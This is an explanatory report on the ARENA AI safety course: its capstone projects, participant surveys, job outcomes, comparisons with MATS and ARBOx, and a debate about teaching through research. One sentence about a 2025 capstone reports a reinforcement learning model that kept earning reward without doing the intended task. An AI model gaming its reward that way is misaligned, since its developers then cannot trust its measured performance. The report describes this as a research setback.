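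ARENA added all this without making the course longer. Some of the alignment science exercises take more than a day to do comfortably, and the interpretability week was already crowded. One participant in the eighth cohort asked whether interpretability should get less emphasis now that the industry's priorities are changing. O'Rourke and McDougall had wondered something similar in 2023. Participants also asked for scalable oversight, which the organisers had wanted to cover since the second cohort.

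Another common request was for material on working with AI agents that write code. This seems overdue for an engineering course. The call for the ninth cohort still suggested GPT-3 and GPT-4 as study aids, although much stronger coding tools were available by then. Participants need to write some of the code themselves to understand it, but in a research job they are likely to spend a lot of time directing AI agents and checking their code.

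### The capstone week

The capstone lasts one working week. ARENA strongly encourages participants to replicate a research paper related to the course and, if they can, extend its results. It also supports participants' own projects if they are small and well defined. It suggests, for example, applying path patching, the method from the indirect object exercises, to another task. TAs supervise the work, but participants have to make more of the decisions than in the taught weeks.

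In the fourth cohort, for example, Kutasov and Steinberg used that time for *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, a study of a small transformer that reads chess games in standard notation and predicts the next character. Earlier researchers had trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on it. An SAE is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Thirty of the features seemed to identify perfectly whether the player to move was in check, and the pair wanted to know whether the model used them.

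They found that some of the features were quite specific, such as one for check from a knight. When they increased the activity of all 30, the model became much more likely to move the king, so at least some of the features affected its predictions. But almost half of the SAE's features responded mainly to one part of the notation, such as the full stop before a move. The pair concluded that many of the 30 probably had no effect at the point in the text that the earlier researchers had studied.

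Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, although the position already shows it. When Kutasov and Steinberg removed the sign, the 30 features almost never activated, and the model's chance of predicting a legal move fell from about 100% to 60%. Prince later concluded in a blog post that the model relied heavily on the plus sign instead of working out whether the king was under attack. This explains only part of the result, because Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected even fewer legal moves if the model had lost all information about the check. It must have kept some of that information elsewhere. They warned that their five days of work could contain bugs they had missed.

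In *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, another pair from the same cohort describes spending four days replicating an experiment with steering vectors on a small Llama model from Meta. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The method they replicated searches for vectors that, when added at an early layer, change the activity at a later layer as much as possible. Researchers then see what each vector does, rather than choosing a behaviour in advance.

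The pair trained 128 vectors and found some that made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese. They spent much of their time working out how large the vectors should be, since small ones did little and large ones produced nonsense. The best size was around 0.7 on their scale, although some answers were already incomprehensible there. In four days, the pair showed that the method also works on a much smaller model, a modest but useful result.

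ARENA has linked to the chess project in its calls for applicants since the fifth cohort, so the project is probably better than most capstones. Some capstones don't work out. *ARENA 6.0 Capstone* (Baroni and Baker, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning project that fell short because the model kept finding ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended, and because five days were too few for two people with little experience of the method.

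Participants in each of the last three cohorts have asked for more capstone time, but ARENA has kept the course at five weeks. Since 2025, it has also used the last week to help people plan their careers, after participants in the fourth cohort found the end of the programme rather abrupt. The week now includes talks on finding work in AI safety, with time for questions and advice, and one-to-one conversations with former participants who work in the field. Matthew Wearden of MATS and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave the talks for the eighth cohort.

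These sessions are useful to people who may start applying for jobs the following week, but they take time away from the projects. The eighth cohort also had a hackathon, which gave participants a second chance to do a small research project.

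## What participants gain, and ARENA's place beside MATS and lab hiring

On the last day of the course, participants fill in a survey about the same skills they rated before it began. They score themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) and answer some multiple-choice and open questions. ARENA bases most of its impact reports on these two surveys.

All 26 people who finished the eighth cohort answered both, so the results leave out only the one person who dropped out. But as with the second cohort, there was no comparison group or skills test, so a higher score shows only that participants felt more capable.

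### Five cohorts compared

| Cohort | Enjoyment | Value of being at LISA | Interpretability, before and after | Reinforcement learning, before and after | Evals, before and after | Full-time safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 | – | – | – | 4 of 33 |
| 5.0 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 8 of 28 |
| 6.0 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4 of 27 |
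| 7.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | None reported |
| 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 6 of 26 |

The fourth cohort rated their skills on specific tasks out of 7, and only at the end of the programme, so there is no gain to compare. A few other figures are slightly uncertain. ARENA later quoted the sixth cohort's enjoyment score as 8.7, and it gives the eighth cohort's final interpretability score as both 6.4 and 6.3.

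The gains have been fairly steady, between 2.4 and 3.6 points in every subject and cohort, and were largest in evals each time. Final scores alone can be misleading. The seventh cohort finished a point higher than the eighth in reinforcement learning, but it had also started a point higher, and ARENA noted that some of its members already knew the subject quite well.

Participants reported larger gains when ARENA asked about a particular task. In the eighth cohort, average confidence rose from 2.9 to 7.6 for building an agent that learns by PPO, and from 4.5 to 8.3 for designing and building a language-model agent. Average confidence in building a simple one-layer transformer from scratch reached 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves full marks. These answers are probably more reliable than ratings for a whole field, because people know what the task involves and have just tried it. However,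 they had help from a partner and a TA, which makes it harder to judge what they could do alone.

Participants may also have rated themselves inaccurately at the start. Some in the sixth cohort told ARENA that they only discovered during the course how much they didn't know. If their first ratings were too high, the surveys would understate what they learned. ARENA therefore asked the next two cohorts how accurate their first answers had been. The seventh split about evenly between too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right, but a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, which would make their progress look larger than it was.

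When ARENA asked the eighth cohort an open-ended question about their most valuable gain, 18 participants mentioned machine-learning skills and knowledge, 12 personal connections and five the confidence to take on safety work. In the sixth cohort, connections and confidence both came ahead of skills, and in the fourth, meeting talented, like-minded people came first. A survey focused on technical skills may therefore miss much of what some participants gain.

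Participants also tend to leave more certain that AI safety is the right field for them. The eighth cohort's average certainty rose from 7.4 to 8.7, the largest increase in the five cohorts. Two people in the fourth cohort became less certain, which ARENA also considers useful.

### How much time the course saves

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level on their own. In the eighth cohort, the average estimates were 2.6 weeks for the fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evals. These add up to 9.6 weeks, 5.6 more than the four taught weeks at ARENA. The totals for the four earlier cohorts ranged from 9.3 to 10.8 weeks.

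Reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 of the weeks saved and evals for only 0.3, even though evals had the largest gain in skill. People can learn a lot from a week of material and still think they could have managed it alone. Only one person in the eighth cohort chose evals as their favourite part of the course. Participants often found the exercises less polished than the earlier ones and wanted clearer guidance on what makes a good eval, including on baselines and statistical significance. Several of those who criticised the week still wanted ARENA to keep it.

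The estimate for interpretability fell from 3.5 weeks in the sixth cohort to 3.2 in the seventh and 2.4 in the eighth. ARENA doesn't explain the drop. One possible reason is that some people in the eighth cohort finished only about half the material, so they had less to reproduce on their own.

All these figures are guesses about something participants hadn't done, and they depend on the large assumption that people would have kept going. A participant in the fifth cohort told ARENA that their momentum had been fading after a week of studying the material at home. One in the eighth doubted that they would have learned even 10% of the material alone.

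Some people do finish. In *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, Zhang (2026) rated the experience 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment. Zhang is a software engineer who had studied some machine learning during a master's degree, before GPT-2 came out, and had started learning interpretability with an AI tutor earlier in 2026. Zhang found the order of the sections sometimes confusing and said that studying alone could be isolating. The score is about as high as those from the in-person cohorts, but people who give up are less likely to write about it.

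Zhang often consulted a guide by Leon Lang, *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*. Lang warns that people working alone should expect to get stuck more often and for longer. He counts nine days of material in the interpretability week, more than the in-person participants attempt. Independent learners can be selective too. *ARENA learning experience*, a log from 2023, records 42.7 hours in total and a skipped exercise on ray tracing that seemed too advanced to be necessary. That is far less than 9.6 weeks, though the aim wasn't to match what the London participants learn.

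### Jobs at the end of the course

ARENA aims, among other things, to speed up people's move into AI safety careers. Six of the 26 people who finished the eighth cohort had full-time safety jobs starting within four months, but ARENA states that all six had their offers before the course began. The course therefore didn't get them hired, though it may help them do those jobs better.

Another six were in hiring processes, two of which resulted directly from the participants being at ARENA and LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because a hiring process can end in rejection. Of the rest, eight were applying for safety jobs, five planned to apply later and one intended to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

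The earlier cohorts had similar results. In the fifth, eight people had confirmed positions, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students, and most had received their offers before the course. In the sixth, four had confirmed positions, one had found a part-time role through ARENA, and at least two were in hiring processes they had started because of it. For the seventh, ARENA reported no confirmed jobs and one hiring process that came directly from the course, and said the job market was still highly competitive. Across the last three cohorts, ARENA can reasonably claim credit for at least five hiring processes and one part-time role among 82 people.

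ARENA reported that four of the fourth cohort's 33 participants had secured full-time safety jobs, but didn't say when the offers had come. One reader, impressed that four people had got through full hiring processes within four weeks, asked whether the employers were also at LISA and what would have happened without the programme. ARENA had cited the same four jobs to defend its cost-effectiveness to another reader, but that reply didn't address the counterfactual either. Given what ARENA later disclosed about the fifth and eighth cohorts, some of the four may well have had their offers before they arrived.

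As with the second cohort, jobs counted this early are a poor measure of success. ARENA would need to survey the same people again after six months or a year, and none of its five impact reports includes such a follow-up. The reports do mention individual successes, such as Liza Tennant, a fifth-cohort participant with a PhD from University College London, who was a researcher at Google DeepMind by the time she spoke to the sixth cohort. But she already knew enough to give her own cohort a guest talk on reinforcement learning, so her later job is weak evidence of what ARENA added.

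### ARENA and the research fellowships

ARENA tells applicants that its alumni have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, and to engineering jobs at Apollo Research, UK AISI and METR, which tests what AI systems can do. It also says some have started their own safety organisations. It doesn't give numbers, so applicants can't tell how common each route is.

cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual hiring routes, similarly describes ARENA as "the skills on-ramp that makes the research programs accessible". MATS fellows do research instead of taught exercises, and each has a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research.

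| Programme | Length | Main activity | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 9.0 | 5 weeks | Taught exercises and a one-week capstone | None |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | Research with a mentor | $5,000 a month |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Research in small teams, leading to a publication | £15,000 in total |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | Moving into full-time safety work or founding an organisation | $8,400 a month |

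MATS also gave its autumn fellows $8,000 a month for computing and paid for housing, meals and travel. Its winter fellowship lasts 12 weeks, with an optional extension of 6 to 12 months. For someone who has to give up a salary, MATS is therefore much easier to afford per month than ARENA, although it takes longer. In autumn 2026 people had to choose between the two, because ARENA 9.0 ran entirely within MATS's ten weeks.

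ARENA is an introductory course, but it isn't clearly easier to get into than the programmes that follow it. Its acceptance rate for the eighth cohort falls within the range of about 3% to 10% that cleverhack gives for selective full-time research programmes. MATS also welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience if they show strong reasoning and research potential. ARENA may help such people, but they can apply to MATS without it. Some people, including part of the eighth cohort, take ARENA after a research programme.

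### What employers look for

There is little direct evidence of what employers think of ARENA. OpenAI and Anthropic recruiters showed interest after the second cohort, and staff from Apollo Research, UK AISI and MATS have since given careers talks to participants. These organisations evidently think the participants are worth meeting, but that doesn't show how much weight hiring managers give the course.

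In autumn 2026, Anthropic opened a paid residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers. It wrote that, as models improve, the most important abilities in AI research are increasingly "to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing". Residents don't need a background in machine learning and get time to study it after they arrive. ARENA would be teaching the easier part of the job if Anthropic's view also applied to junior staff, but a new engineer is more likely to need practical skills to get a first job. Anthropic was recruiting people with long experience of leading technical work, and could expect them to have good judgement already.

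### The proposal to teach through research

A research manager at MATS who had attended ARENA and worked there as a TA wrote *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* (2026). The proposal calls the programme "obviously valuable" but similarly argues that the knowledge in its exercises is not what new safety researchers most lack. The exercises are small, have a right answer and come with tests that check the code. In research, people have to decide what experiment to run, set up the computing and judge whether a strange result means anything, usually while an AI model writes some of the code.

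The author therefore wanted ARENA to replace most of its teaching with four one-week research projects. The first three would cover interpretability, evals, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the fourth week, participants would choose a topic or contribute to open-source software. An optional week beforehand would teach skills such as project management, as well as research engineering, including how to estimate computing needs and work with AI coding tools. Applicants would learn the existing ARENA material in advance and take an automated test on it. MATS fellows could mentor the projects, which would give them mentoring practice.

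The first objection in the comments was that someone with a job who spent one day every two weeks on a set of exercises would need most of a year to qualify. The author replied that people could get most of the value from a selection of the exercises, often without finishing them. As an ARENA participant, the author had tried only two of the five large sets at the end of the interpretability week, but could still help others with the rest as a TA.

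Another commenter expected participants to be rusty and to spend part of each week reviewing the exercises. The commenter also said organisers would have to prepare projects of 20 to 30 hours with clear goals, and would still need TAs to solve coding problems. The commenter thought the new programme would work better after ARENA than in place of it, because many good programmers don't have time to learn the material alone.

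James Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, liked the idea of week-long research projects but wanted them to be a separate programme. The author had argued that the new format would be easier to expand because it needed fewer TAs. Hindmarch replied that TAs weren't the main limit on ARENA's growth and that inexperienced researchers would probably need more help from them. The author accepted his account of ARENA's limits and withdrew the claim that easier expansion was a major benefit.

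Hindmarch agreed that four weeks of research would probably be more effective for people who had already learned the ARENA material. But he doubted that enough applicants would get that far, and noted that many programmes already offered research while relatively few taught technical skills. This is the strongest reply to the proposal, because the value of changing ARENA depends on what else people can attend. The author replied that most ARENA participants are already past the early stage and could do solid research projects without the course. That may be true of those who come from safety fellowships, but it is less likely to be true of a physicist or software engineer who has never trained a neural network.

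### Teaching, selection and signalling

The proposal's author also made a more serious claim, that ARENA's main benefit to the field was to signal to other programmes which people were good. As evidence, the author said that many participants had already done safety research, and that at least four alumni of ARBOx, the two-week Oxford course built on ARENA's material, had gone on to leading fellowships. One was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, two were at LASR Labs and one was at MATS. The author asked what ARENA's extra three weeks added if people could do so well after two.

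Hindmarch thought the four alumni suggested the opposite, that a structured course makes people better applicants. The author then clarified that "signalling" might be the wrong word, arguing that ARBOx, ARENA and the fellowships look for similar people, so those four would have had a very good chance of a fellowship without any course. Four successes aren't enough to test this argument about selection. We would also need to know how many ARBOx alumni applied to fellowships and how similar people fared without the course.

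Lester, the president of the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, who had worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, offered another explanation. He thought much of ARBOx's value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. These benefits probably don't grow in proportion to the length of a course, so a short one could do nearly as well. Participants also rated ARBOx 9.15 out of 10 on average for helping them develop technical skills, much higher than they rated its value as a signal. Lester acknowledged that such answers can mislead, and ARBOx was running a follow-up survey after six months.

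The author recommended ARBOx over ARENA because ARBOx offers much of the value in 40% of the time. Lester agreed that many people get more than 40% of the value, but replied that people with five free weeks should care more about how much they learn in total. Of 19 people who answered a survey after the second ARBOx course, 14 were happy with its length and five wanted it to be longer. Some people do both courses. In *deco's quick takes*, deco describes taking ARBOx and ARENA after a career programming in Apple's Swift language, and often being the weaker partner in pair programming at Oxford.

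Hindmarch mentioned better evidence, which ARENA hasn't published. ARENA looked at what happened to people it didn't select and found that attending had an effect for applicants near the borderline. The comparison is useful because applicants just above and just below the borderline should be similar in ability. But Hindmarch admitted that it doesn't separate teaching from signalling, since a fellowship might prefer someone simply because ARENA had accepted them. ARENA has also given participants a LinkedIn certificate since the fifth cohort, which makes it easy to show that they attended.

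The author agreed that people gain more by attending ARENA than by not attending, because they work harder there and have good support. The two still disagreed about whether participants would gain even more from four weeks of research, which both thought was hard to measure. No programme has yet compared ARENA with four weeks of research.

### Writing code by hand

In a comment agreeing with *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former ARENA participant who had also completed MATS wrote that most of the valuable material would fit into a week and that solving the exercises hadn't helped much with research. The commenter thought AI coding agents made the problem worse, because they could now handle many of the details that fill the exercises. For this person, the most valuable gains had been confidence, friendships, contact with people at LISA and the validation of getting in.

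This is one person's experience, but that person has tried both kinds of programme. It also fits the surveys in which participants valued confidence and connections as much as technical skills. However, the eighth cohort put skills well ahead, even though capable coding agents were widely available by then. The former participant agreed that researchers need the underlying knowledge, but expected them to pick it up while doing research.

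How well that works probably depends on what people already know. Someone who has never built a transformer will struggle to tell whether an agent has built one correctly. An experienced engineer may need only a few days of exercises before practising with agents is a better use of time. ARENA could let such engineers move on sooner, as it already does by making the first week optional.
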